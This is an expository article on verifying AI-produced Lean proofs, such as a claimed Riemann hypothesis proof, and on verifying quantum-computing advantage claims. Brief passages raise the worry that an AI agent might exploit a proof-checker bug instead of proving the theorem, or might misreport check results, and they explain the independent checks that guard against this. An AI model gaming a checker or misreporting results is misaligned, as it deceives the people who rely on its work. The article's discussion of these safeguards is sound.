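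Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem, for example if the file redefines "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something trivial. To guard against this, the community wrote a short *challenge* file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems without proving them. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves matches the one in the challenge exactly.

Someone could also cheat by assuming a proof's conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland's audit found that the five main theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean and none mentioning the zeta function. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows an element to be picked from any nonempty collection. The third allows equivalent objects to be merged into a single object.

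### Several kernels and a verified checker

The last question was whether the kernel itself could be wrong. Checkers read an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only the raw proof, which protects them from code hidden in the source files that can run when Lean code is compiled.

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean uses it by default | Accepted |
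| nanoda | An independent kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | An independent kernel written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |

Some checkers failed at first. Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The version of con-leche that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted it. These were failures of completeness, in which a checker can't process a valid proof. They are less dangerous than failures of soundness, in which a checker accepts a false proof.

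Serious kernel bugs were a real danger in 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that researchers had found very few of them for years, until AI models became good at finding them. A short burst of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the promised proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

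Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The bug that allowed this affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This would have been a serious problem if the official build had been the only check. But Sutherland built con-leche with version 4.36, and the bug was fixed in 4.34. A proof that relied on the bug would also have had to pass nanoda's check, and other programmers wrote nanoda in another language.

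Agreement between kernels gives less protection against a flaw in Lean's logic, because every kernel that implements the logic faithfully would share the flaw. To guard against this, Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche instead comes with a single formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. It accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and axioms) in the export.

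This guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which hardly any mathematician doubts, and that the compiler and processor run con-leche's code correctly. It is also partly circular if Lean checked con-leche's soundness proof, as it probably did, since con-leche is written in Lean. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would get through only if a bug had spoiled that soundness proof and con-leche and several unrelated kernels all failed on the same 62-gigabyte file, which is very unlikely.

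### A check run by an AI agent

Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, which launched programs that other people had written. Claude also helped to produce the proof, and Anthropic employs the proof's author, but this apparent conflict of interest matters little because those programs, rather than Claude, accepted or rejected the proof.

Sutherland also published the exported proof, the logs, the exact commands and a *hash* of each large file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte. If Claude Code had misreported a result, the next person to run the same commands would have found out. The con-leche check takes less than four minutes with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads.

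The protection comes from people who repeat the check, and a famous problem attracts many of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. When Buzzard published his four questions the following month, the tools to test for the last two were available, but nobody had yet run those tests on many of the results, as Torres notes.

### What the kernel does not check

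A kernel confirms that a proof matches a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intend. Lean's conventions can make this harder. For example, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another in Lean has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The claim that *n* − 1 is less than *n* is therefore false in Lean when *n* is 0. With a different claim, the same convention could make a hard theorem trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

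This risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and experts in both Lean and number theory have examined it. The risk is greater for a new theorem about newly defined objects, where an AI model may have written both the definitions and the proof. As with the delivery company's missing capacity rule, somebody has to read the formulation.

A formal proof also doesn't establish that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined the Lean proof that accompanied an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Torres reports that they found it doesn't correspond to the written proof. The written proof could therefore contain a mistake even if the Lean code is perfect, because the kernel checks only the code. Alpöge's release avoids this problem because it has no written proof.

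The kernel also doesn't explain the proofs it checks. Mathematicians can now safely use the Riemann hypothesis, and many theorems that had assumed it hold outright. But Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years. Buzzard compiled the earlier Fermat proof himself, and still said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

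Even before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians could check a proof without fully understanding it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used the software to verify a difficult proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze. The team confirmed the proof with minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze understood the argument but wanted reassurance that it was right. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians already have that reassurance but still have to work out the argument.

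A readable proof has the opposite weakness. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months reading it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

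## Testing quantum hardware beyond the reach of classical simulation

Samples from a large quantum circuit can't be checked by multiplying factors or replaying a log, so experimenters test the hardware by estimating how faithfully it ran the circuit. In such an experiment, they claim both that no classical computer can do the task in a reasonable time (hardness) and that the quantum processor did it reasonably well (fidelity). Establishing both is difficult because the obvious way to measure fidelity is to simulate the circuit classically.

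### How to score random samples

In random circuit sampling, the processor runs randomly chosen gates and returns strings of *n* bits. On an ideal device, interference makes some strings several times more likely than average and others almost impossible, so a working processor should return the likely ones more often than chance.

*Linear cross-entropy benchmarking* (XEB) measures this tendency. A classical computer simulates the circuit, finds the ideal probability *p*(*x*) of each string *x* that the processor returned, and computes

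score = 2^*n* × (mean of *p*(*x*) over the samples) − 1.

Guessing strings uniformly gives a mean probability of 1/2^*n* and a score of 0. To see what an ideal device scores, let *z* = 2^*n* × *p*(*x*), the string's probability divided by the average. In a deep random circuit, the share of strings with a given *z* falls off as e^(−*z*). An ideal device returns each string in proportion to its probability, so the values of *z* among its samples follow *z*e^(−*z*). That distribution has a mean of 2, which gives a score of 1.

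If a fraction *F* of runs return the ideal sample and noise replaces the sample with a uniformly random string in the rest, the score is *F*. Experimenters therefore use the score to estimate fidelity, although real noise may not behave this simply.

The calculation uses the ideal probabilities, which a classical computer can't produce for the hardest circuits, so nobody can score those circuits directly.

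### Extrapolating from easier circuits

Researchers usually score easier circuits and infer the fidelity of the hard one from the results. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues took this approach in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (1 December 2026). Their hardest circuit had 78 qubits, 40 cycles and 1,330 two-qubit gates. The processor collected a million samples in 22 seconds, whereas they estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 1,500 years to compute the ideal probability of a single string using their method.

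They ran two kinds of easier circuit at the same depth. For the *patched* circuits, they removed the gates between different regions of the chip, which left three or four patches of at most 26 qubits. A classical computer can simulate and score each patch, and the product of the scores estimates the fidelity of the whole. This test can't detect errors in the removed gates. For the *mirror* circuits, they ran a random circuit for half the depth and then its exact inverse, which should return every qubit to its starting value. They could count how often this happened without any simulation.

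The two estimates agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles, and the estimated fidelity of the hardest circuit was about 0.00018. In the simple picture of noise, this means that about 180 of the million samples came from the ideal distribution and the rest were random strings.

A million samples are too few to confirm this figure, even with the ideal probabilities. For nearly random strings, *z* has a standard deviation of about 1, so the score has a statistical error of about 0.001, more than five times the score. Reducing the error to a third of the score would take about 280 million samples, or 100 minutes at the same rate.

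A good score also doesn't prove that the samples came from the right distribution. Sedrakyan and colleagues explain that cutting a circuit in half and simulating the halves separately could match the hardware's score with far less computation, although the samples would have a fidelity of only about 10^−8. They estimate that Frontier would need 2.7 million years for the harder task of sampling at the hardware's fidelity, using one particular algorithm. A simulation that stored the full state would take 1,200 years if memory were unlimited.

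More generally, Menssen and colleagues point out that verifying a distribution is at least as hard as faking it when the distribution is spread over very many strings and the verifier has no secret information about the circuit. An experimenter can avoid this problem by hiding a secret in the circuit or by relying on knowledge of the device that produced the samples.

### The 2019 claim

In 2019, Google made the best-known claim to have run a quantum computation beyond the reach of classical simulation. Its 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that Google estimated would take a classical supercomputer 10,000 years. Google inferred the fidelity of the processor's output from simplified circuits.

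*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classical simulations that followed Google's 10,000-year estimate. That estimate applied to one algorithm and was never a lower bound. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do the task in about two and a half days. Tensor-network methods then cut the actual computation to days on a small cluster of GPUs, and later to hours and minutes. Eventually, a team with 1,432 GPUs produced better samples in less time than Google's processor had taken. These results overturned the claim that the task was hard for classical computers, but they didn't show that the processor had failed to run its circuit.

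### Doped Clifford sampling

On 30 July, IBM (2026) announced an experiment with the University of Chicago that was meant to replace extrapolation with a guarantee. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* calls the older way of estimating fidelity a "proxy of a proxy".

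The July circuit had 70 qubits in a chain. After it was simulated classically, the experimenters switched to 64 qubits in a ring. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the 64-qubit version. The method, *doped Clifford sampling*, has five steps.

**A circuit that can be simulated.** The experimenters start with a random circuit of 73 layers made only of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can track easily, and they can measure the fidelity of its final state without simulating the noise. For example, suppose two qubits should be in an equal superposition of 00 and 11. Ideally, their results always agree when both are measured in the usual Z basis or both in the X basis, and always disagree in the Y basis. If each prediction holds in 95% of runs, and we count +1 when it holds and −1 when it fails, each has an average of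 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the fidelity is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.925. The 64-qubit state has 2^64 such predictions, but a random sample is enough to estimate their average, and Martiel and colleagues used 80.

Twelve extra qubits, called check qubits, interact with the others at chosen points. They all read 0 at the end of a faultless run, but a fault in most parts of the circuit flips at least one of them. The checks detect 93% of single faults.

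The experimenters kept only the runs in which every check returned 0, about one in 2,600. These runs had a fidelity of 0.38, 131 times higher than without the checks.

A classical computer could still do all of this easily, so the experimenters add T gates, which lie outside the Clifford set. A T gate shifts the phase of a qubit's 1 state by an eighth of a turn. Mathematically, it is a combination of doing nothing and applying a Z flip, which shifts that phase by half a turn. So if no check would detect a Z flip at some point in the circuit, no check will detect a T gate there either. The experimenters put 314 T gates in such places, the most the design allowed. On IBM's hardware, a T gate only changes the timing reference for later control pulses, so it should add no noise.

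The checks reject the same faults in the Clifford circuit as in the hard circuit, which adds T gates, and the share of accepted runs was statistically the same for both. But a fault that is harmless in the Clifford circuit may do harm once the T gates are present. Martiel and colleagues simulated the noise and estimated that such faults could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.010. After allowing for statistical error in both the Clifford circuit's fidelity and this estimate, they concluded with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349.

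The bound assumes that the noise consists of random X, Y and Z faults. The experimenters bring the noise closer to this form by adding random gates that cancel out in a faultless run. The bound also assumes that the T gates are noiseless and that the noise is the same with and without them. These assumptions are weaker than those behind XEB because they allow faults to be strong, uneven and correlated in space and time. Martiel and colleagues interleaved the different runs over five hours so that any drift would affect them equally. The bound held when they tested it on circuits with 5 and 75 T gates, where other ways of estimating fidelity still work.

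### Two classical replies

The first reply, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026), came in August. It used 256 GPUs to compute the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings from the 70-qubit chain in 37.3 minutes. The hardware had taken 16.1 minutes to produce the strings.

Manabe and colleagues simulated the circuit from one end of the qubit chain to the other. An ordinary simulation would have gone through the 70 layers in order and stored 2^70 amplitudes. Neighbouring qubits share a gate in every second layer, so about 35 gates connect the part of the chain already processed to the rest. Each of these gates adds one two-valued link, so the calculation has to store 2^35 numbers, or 256 GiB. The T gates act on single qubits and add no links, so the calculation would have taken just as long without them.

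Closing the chain into a ring defeats this approach. The processed part of a ring has two boundaries, with 36 or 37 gates crossing each, so the calculation would have to store about 2^73 numbers, more than the 2^64 amplitudes of the full 64-qubit state. The experimenters posted the ring version in September.

In November, Qiu and colleagues produced samples for the ring and for an earlier IBM circuit that was still unanswered, using eight GPUs:

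| Circuit | Produced by | Fidelity | XEB score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | IBM processor | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1,950 s |
| 70 qubits, no T gates | Eight GPUs | Exact up to rounding | 1.03 | 1,265 s |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | IBM processor | At least 0.349 | 0.39 | 870 s |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | Eight GPUs | At least 0.908 | 1.01 | 864 s |

The circuit without T gates was a Clifford circuit that the experimenters had made harder by measuring the qubits in an unusual way. They had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10^25 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. But the circuit entangles the qubits so strongly that, for a suitable choice of 35 qubits, the results are fair coin flips. Qiu and colleagues drew those 35 bits with a random-number generator, computed the state of the other 35 qubits given those values, and sampled from it. The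 calculation takes 256 GiB of memory for 70 qubits but would take 256 TiB for 90, so slightly larger circuits of this kind would still be out of reach.

For the ring with T gates, Qiu and colleagues drew the first 44 of the 64 bits uniformly at random, computed the amplitudes of all 2^20 ways to complete the string, and used those amplitudes to draw the remaining 20 bits. This method is approximate because some 44-bit beginnings are slightly more likely than others. To measure the error, they chose 64 of the 1,389 samples before the run and recomputed them at higher precision. The comparison gave the lower bound of 0.908. With only 64 recomputed samples, the bound could not have exceeded 0.911 even for a perfect sampler.

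The difference between 864 and 870 seconds means little because the classical time excludes queueing and some start-up. Qiu and colleagues treat the two times as equal. Since the samples are independent, doubling the number of GPUs would roughly halve the classical time.

### Why the checks made simulation easier

The classical method succeeded because most of the T gates were near the end of the circuit. Each check detects faults at many earlier points, and it covers more qubits in earlier layers. Near the start, several checks usually cover each qubit and together detect every kind of fault, so a T gate can't be placed there. Near the end, many places are uncovered. Of the ring's 314 T gates, 278 are in the last ten layers and only one is in the first 50.

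A T gate near the end of the circuit has few gates after it, so it can influence only a few nearby qubits. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, late T gates add some running time, but only early ones enlarge the table of numbers that the computer has to store. When they moved 36 T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks, the table grew from 2^39 entries to 2^54, far more than the roughly 2^40 their software can handle.

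Qiu and colleagues argue that a circuit can be both verifiable and hard to simulate. They construct circuits with any number of permitted T gates and no loss of certified fidelity, and they show that the number of checks does not determine how many places are available for T gates. In randomly generated circuits with as many layers as qubits, the checks ruled out most early places, but the few that remained were enough to make this kind of simulation computationally demanding. With one and a half times as many layers as qubits, the checks usually ruled out every early place.

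The experimenters responded within a week of the classical result by posting a revised 64-qubit circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. The best table Qiu and colleagues could find for this circuit has 2^61 entries, which would fill 16 EiB at 8 bytes each. The new circuit is therefore beyond their method, although another method might work.

### What failed and what survived

The classical results undermined the hardness of two doped circuits but supported the certificates of both. Once somebody had computed the exact probabilities, it was possible to score the hardware's own samples:

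| Doped circuit | Certified fidelity | Score from exact probabilities | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-qubit chain (July) | At least 0.284 | 0.350 | Simulated in August |
| 64-qubit ring (September) | At least 0.349 | 0.390 | Sampled in November |
| Revised ring (November) | At least 0.162 | Not available | Beyond the method that sampled the September ring |

The score for the chain uses a logarithmic version of XEB, and its 95% interval runs from 0.298 to 0.403. Both scores are above the certified minimum, which is consistent with the certificates. This evidence isn't conclusive, because errors in reading out the qubits can make XEB overestimate fidelity, as Martiel and colleagues note. But the certificates were published before the exact probabilities existed, so this was a real test, which a processor that performed much worse than certified would probably have failed.

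The revised ring has 7 checks instead of 12, and its certified fidelity is less than half that of the earlier version. This fits the idea that a circuit has limited room for both early T gates and good checks, though two circuits are too few to establish a trend.

The certificate is also of limited use to a customer. At a fidelity of 0.35, the simple picture of noise implies that about a third of the samples are good, but nothing shows which ones. The certificate comes from measurements the operator makes on the device, so someone who receives only a list of strings can't tell whether a quantum computer produced them. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge this and mention work on circuits with secrets that a classical verifier could check.

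### Estimating a number instead of drawing samples

Many scientific uses of quantum computers involve computing a number, such as the average magnetisation of a material. Noise usually pulls the measured value towards zero, so experimenters have to correct for it through *error mitigation*. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions behind the correction.

IBM's 127-qubit magnet experiment of 2023 shows the risk of assuming that a problem is hard for classical computers because some classical methods fail on it. IBM compared its results with tensor-network calculations that broke down as entanglement grew, but several groups soon simulated the experiment classically. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of the field, a tensor network arranged in the same pattern as the processor's qubits gave more accurate answers than the quantum computer in less time.

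Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, announced in October 2025, used up to 65 qubits. The processor runs a circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how the disturbance has spread. It repeats this sequence so that different paths through the circuit interfere. Google estimated that its processor was 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer, and called the result verifiable because another quantum computer of similar quality should obtain the same number.

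*Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's experiment among those that validated their methods on smaller circuits. The simulations of IBM's sampling circuits don't apply to Google's experiment, because it estimates a different kind of quantity. But the claimed speedup of 13,000 times, like the 2019 estimate of 10,000 years, compares the processor only with the classical methods Google considered. Repeating the experiment on a second machine would support the estimated value, but not the claim that classical computers can't calculate it.

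### Algorithmiq: changing the noise on purpose

Barron and colleagues, from IBM, the software company Algorithmiq and several universities, ran a related echo experiment on 56 qubits with 1,488 two-qubit gates. They object in general to validation by classical comparison, arguing that it is circular to trust a quantum computer only where it agrees with a classical one when its purpose is to go beyond what classical computers can do.

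Their circuit runs an evolution, slightly rotates some of the qubits, runs the evolution in reverse and measures how much of the original signal comes back. With no rotation, the ideal signal is exactly 1, so any shortfall is due to noise. The correction assumes that noise weakens the signal by the same factor with a rotation. In an invented example, if the processor measures 0.40 without a rotation and 0.26 with one, the corrected signal is 0.26/0.40 = 0.65.

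Classical methods couldn't determine whether the corrected values were right. The experimenters varied a setting that controls how strongly the circuit scatters information. A tensor-network method matched the quantum result when scattering was weak, and a method that tracks how the measured quantity spreads through the circuit matched it when scattering was strong. At intermediate levels of scattering, the two methods disagreed with each other and with the quantum computer.

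Barron and colleagues therefore tested the correction by changing the noise. They slowed the gates, used a second IBM processor and deliberately added errors. The raw signal varied by a factor of two across five settings, but the corrected values stayed within 0.03 of one another. If the rotation had made the circuit noticeably more sensitive to noise, the corrected value should have shifted as the noise increased. The test would not expose an error that was the same in every setting, such as a mistake in the circuit. On shallower circuits, where a classical answer was available, the corrected values were slightly too high.

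They also tried a method that gives error bounds. It requires a detailed model of the device's errors, and then runs many versions of the circuit with random extra operations chosen so that the errors cancel on average. The bounds contained the classical answers on shallower circuits. But the number of runs grows quickly with the total noise, and Barron and colleagues did not obtain such bounds for the full-depth circuit. The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page, a public list of claims, requires provable confidence intervals for estimated numbers, yet shows "N/A" for the bounds on a related 49-qubit result.

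In July, IBM (2026) said that no classical method had reliably covered the full range of the problem in the eight months since its release. This supports the claim that the problem is hard for classical methods, but confidence in the quantum result's accuracy still depends on the stability tests.

### Qedma: several partial checks

The Israeli company Qedma worked with IBM, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the start-up BlueQubit to simulate a magnet driven by a repeating sequence of gates. In *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*, Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026) tracked its magnetisation for up to 30 cycles on 51 and 74 qubits. They wanted to know whether a small oscillation that repeats about every four cycles survives in very large systems or dies out.

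No single check covers the whole experiment, so they combined several for the 51-qubit magnet:

| Evidence | Cycles covered |
|---|---|
| Agreement with tensor networks that had converged | Up to about 12 |
| Error mitigation that is unbiased if the noise model is right | Up to 16 |
| Extrapolation from runs with different amounts of noise | Up to 30 |
| Runs on Quantinuum's trapped-ion processors | Selected cycles |

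The methods agreed within statistical error wherever they overlapped. The trapped-ion results are particularly useful evidence because the noise in those machines is very different from the noise in IBM's superconducting chips. But after cycle 16, the results depend on extrapolating to zero noise with an assumed curve, which could be wrong.

The classical methods failed visibly. Two tensor-network calculations that used different amounts of memory began to disagree after about 12 cycles, then drifted upwards to values that made no physical sense. Another method used 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer to track about a trillion terms, but its answers changed with the rule for discarding small terms. On a 21-qubit version of the problem, this method reproduced the oscillation only when it kept 10–20% of all possible terms. Leviatan and colleagues estimate that 51 qubits would require about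 10^30 terms.

Extrapolating from exact simulations of 21, 28 and 35 qubits to an infinite system put the size of the oscillation between −0.0037 and 0.012 (68% interval), a range that includes zero. Adding the quantum results for 51 and 74 qubits narrowed the interval to between 0.0081 and 0.011. This suggests that the oscillation survives, but the conclusion depends on those two quantum data points and on the formula chosen for the extrapolation. An error of 0.01 that varied from cycle to cycle could imitate the effect, while a constant error would matter much less.

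Leviatan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the narrow, ladder-like lattices they studied, and accept that better classical algorithms may reproduce the results. None of the published classical results they considered refuted the claim that classical simulation is hard or the measured values, but both the claim and the measurements are only months old.

### D-Wave's spin glasses

The quantum-annealing company D-Wave made a broader claim in *Science* in March 2025. Its machines simulated *spin glasses*, magnets whose atoms pull their neighbours in conflicting directions, as a magnetic field rapidly weakened. D-Wave estimated that a leading supercomputer would take nearly a million years to match its hardest results. To support the accuracy of its results, the company compared small cases with classical simulations and showed that larger ones followed the scaling laws that theory predicts.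 Following a scaling law is weaker evidence than matching a known answer, because a device can get the overall trend right but individual values wrong.

Researchers in classical simulation challenged the claim almost immediately. D-Wave replied that they hadn't covered all of its problems, problem sizes and measured quantities. In 2026 Joseph Tindall and colleagues published tensor-network simulations of disordered quantum systems in two and three dimensions, also in *Science*. That August, Hernández reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that classical computation was more accurate than the quantum annealer for some spin glasses.

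For those spin glasses, the claim that classical simulation is hard has failed, and the annealer also gave the less accurate answers. The result doesn't settle the other cases in D-Wave's paper. A router should therefore not choose an annealer just because the problem is a spin glass, since the better solver depends on how the spins are connected, how many there are and which quantity the user wants.

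## Protocols by which a classical computer checks a quantum one

Someone who rents a quantum computer over the internet receives only strings of bits and, as *A Framework for Classical Verification of a Remote Quantum Processor* (2026) points out, can't directly tell whether a quantum device produced them. A certificate based on the operator's own measurements, as in doped Clifford sampling, doesn't help. The customer can instead use a *protocol*, an exchange of messages between their own classical computer (the verifier) and the rented machine (the server). The server first sends a message that ties it to a particular quantum state, and only then receives one of two questions about that state, chosen at random. A working quantum computer can answer either question, but a cheating server can prepare for only one and has to guess on the other.

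### Claws and trapdoors

Many of these protocols use a function that is easy to compute and maps exactly two inputs to each output. Such a pair is called a *claw*. Finding one should be practically impossible without the *trapdoor*, a secret piece of data that the verifier keeps.

*Interactive Protocols for Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage* (2021) describes an example based on factoring. The verifier multiplies two secret primes and sends the server the product. The function squares a number below half the product and keeps the remainder after division by the product. If the primes are 7 and 11, then 4 and 18 form a claw, a pair of inputs with the same output, because both squares leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 77. The verifier can use the primes to work out both inputs from the 16. Anyone who finds a claw can factor the product, since 18 − 4 = 14 shares the factor 7 with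 77.

A quantum computer can compute the function on a superposition of all the inputs and then measure only the output. If it gets 16, its memory holds an equal superposition of 4 and 18. Measuring this in the Z basis returns one of the two numbers at random and destroys the superposition. Measuring in the X basis instead returns a random string *d* that always has an even number of 1s in the places where the two numbers' binary forms differ. In binary, 4 is 000100 and 18 is 010010, so these are the second, fourth and fifth places.

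Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth*, explains how Brakerski and colleagues turned this into a test. The server sends an output, and the verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier asks for an input that gives this output. On tails, it asks for a string *d* with the right property, which it checks using the trapdoor. An ideal quantum computer always passes. A classical program can pass every heads round by starting from 4 and computing 16, but on tails it can only guess. It therefore passes three rounds in four, and its chance of passing 48 in a row is about one in a million.

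If a classical program could pass both kinds of round reliably, someone could save its state after the first message and run it from there once for each question. The two answers together would reveal something about the other half of the claw, which the function is supposed to hide. This doesn't work with a quantum computer, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state for one answer destroys the other.

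### Learning with errors

Brakerski and colleagues proved the three-in-four limit for functions based on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of solving equations that contain small mistakes. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, *s* = 3 and *t* = 5, and all arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do at 12. An attacker sees equations such as 2*s* + 7*t* ≈ 8, 5*s* + *t* ≈ 2 and 4*s* + 9*t* ≈ 6, where each right-hand side may be off by one. The exact values are 7, 3 and 6. A computer can try every possible pair here, but with hundreds of unknowns there are too many combinations to try. The usual method of combining equations to eliminate unknowns also combines the errors, until they are too large for the attacker to recover the secret.

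Nobody has found an efficient way to solve LWE, even with a quantum computer, or proved that none exists. In the LWE version of the function, the two inputs of every claw differ by the secret, so finding a claw would solve LWE.

The squaring function is weaker because a large quantum computer could find its claws with Shor's algorithm. This doesn't matter if the verifier only wants to detect a classical computer posing as a quantum one, but controlling what a quantum server does requires a function whose claws the server can't find either. *Classically-Verifiable Quantum Advantage from a Computational Bell Test* (2021) notes that LWE-based functions have this property, so a quantum computer can pass the test without being able to find a claw.

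### Mahadev's protocol

The claw test shows that the server has quantum abilities, but not that it answered the customer's question correctly. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a purely classical verifier could check the answer. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed that it can, provided LWE is hard for quantum computers.

The verifier first translates the yes-or-no question into one about energy. If the answer is "yes", some quantum state has low energy. If it is "no", every state has high energy. The server supports a "yes" by preparing a low-energy state, and measuring each qubit in either the Z or the X basis is enough to estimate the energy. A verifier who could trust the server's measurements would need nothing more. Mahadev's protocol forces the server to measure honestly:

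1. For each qubit, the verifier secretly chooses a Z or an X measurement. For X, it sends the server a function with two inputs for every output. For Z, it sends a function with only one input for every output. The server can't tell the two kinds apart, and the verifier keeps a trapdoor for each function.
2. The server prepares its state and applies the functions in superposition, so that each qubit becomes entangled with the inputs of its function. It measures the outputs and sends them to the verifier. These outputs are its *commitment*.
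3. The verifier tosses a coin to choose a test round or a measurement round.
4. In a test round, the server measures everything in the Z basis and returns a bit and an input for each qubit. The verifier checks that they give the committed output.
5. In a measurement round, the server measures everything in the X basis and returns a bit and a string *d* for each qubit. The verifier decodes these replies with the trapdoors and uses the results to estimate the energy.

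The decoding stops the server from steering the result. For an X qubit, the verifier flips the returned bit if *d* has an odd number of 1s in the places where the claw's two inputs differ. If the claw were 4 and 18 and *d* were 000100, a returned 1 would count as 0. The server can't find the claw, so it can't predict which bits the verifier will flip. For a Z qubit, the committed output has only one possible input, which already fixes the qubit's value. The verifier uses the trapdoor to read that value and ignores the reply.

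The test rounds confirm that the server produced the commitment by actually computing the functions. Mahadev proved that if a server always passes these rounds, no efficient computer can distinguish its results in measurement rounds from honest measurements of some quantum state. If the true answer is "no", no state has low energy, so the server fails. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) puts a cheating server's chance of passing a single run at no more than about 3/4, and repeated runs reduce it.

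Mahadev's protocol uses an exchange of messages instead of a certificate, so it works for every yes-or-no question in BQP, including any outside NP. It doesn't check samples. A customer who wants an estimate can often rephrase it as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a molecule's energy is below a certain value.

The exchange convinces only the verifier, because nobody else has the trapdoors. It also takes four messages: the functions, the commitment, the coin toss and the reply. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removes the interaction after an initial setup, but the verifier must still keep part of that setup secret.

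The main obstacle is hardware, since the server has to compute a cryptographic function in superposition for every qubit it commits. *Experimental Implementation of an Efficient Test of Quantumness* (2022) reports a related test on 11 qubits of a trapped-ion machine, and mentions that another group ran a simplified version of Mahadev's protocol without the required interaction. The 11-qubit experiment shows that the steps work on real hardware, but it doesn't rule out that a classical computer produced the answers, because a laptop can simulate 11 qubits.

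### Hidden traps and separated devices

An older approach gives the verifier a small quantum device that prepares single qubits and sends them to the server. In *blind quantum computing*, the verifier varies how it prepares the qubits so that the server carries out the computation without learning what it is. The verifier also hides *traps* among them, which are qubits whose measurement results it can predict. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions that mix entire test computations with the real ones.

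Suppose the verifier requests 100 runs, randomly chooses 50 as tests, and takes the majority answer from the other 50. To reverse a unanimous answer, a cheating server has to spoil at least 26 of those 50 runs without spoiling a test. If the verifier can detect every spoiled test, the server's chance of succeeding is less than one in a billion. In practice, tests catch only some errors, and noise makes even an honest server fail occasionally, so the verifier needs more runs and has to tolerate some failed tests. The security doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, but the verifier needs a quantum link to the server. Experiments with photons and trapped ions have used only a few qubits.

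A fully classical verifier can avoid assuming that certain problems are hard to solve by using two quantum devices that share entangled qubits but can't communicate. In one test, the verifier sends each device a random bit and gets a bit back. The replies should match, unless both devices received a 1, in which case they should differ. Without entanglement, the best strategy wins 75% of the time, for example by always returning 0. With entanglement, the devices can win about 85% of the time, and a score that high determines almost exactly which state they share and how they measure it. The verifier mixes these tests with steps of the real computation, and neither device can distinguish the two.

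The guarantee no longer holds if the devices can secretly exchange messages. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues point out in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) that customers can't easily rule this out when another company controls the hardware.

### Secrets planted in circuits

Researchers have also tried to avoid long cryptographic circuits by hiding a secret in a simpler circuit. Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed the first such scheme in 2009. The verifier builds a circuit around a secret string, and a quantum computer that runs the circuit returns strings that share an even number of 1s with the secret about 85% of the time. The best classical method Shepherd and Bremner knew reached 75%.

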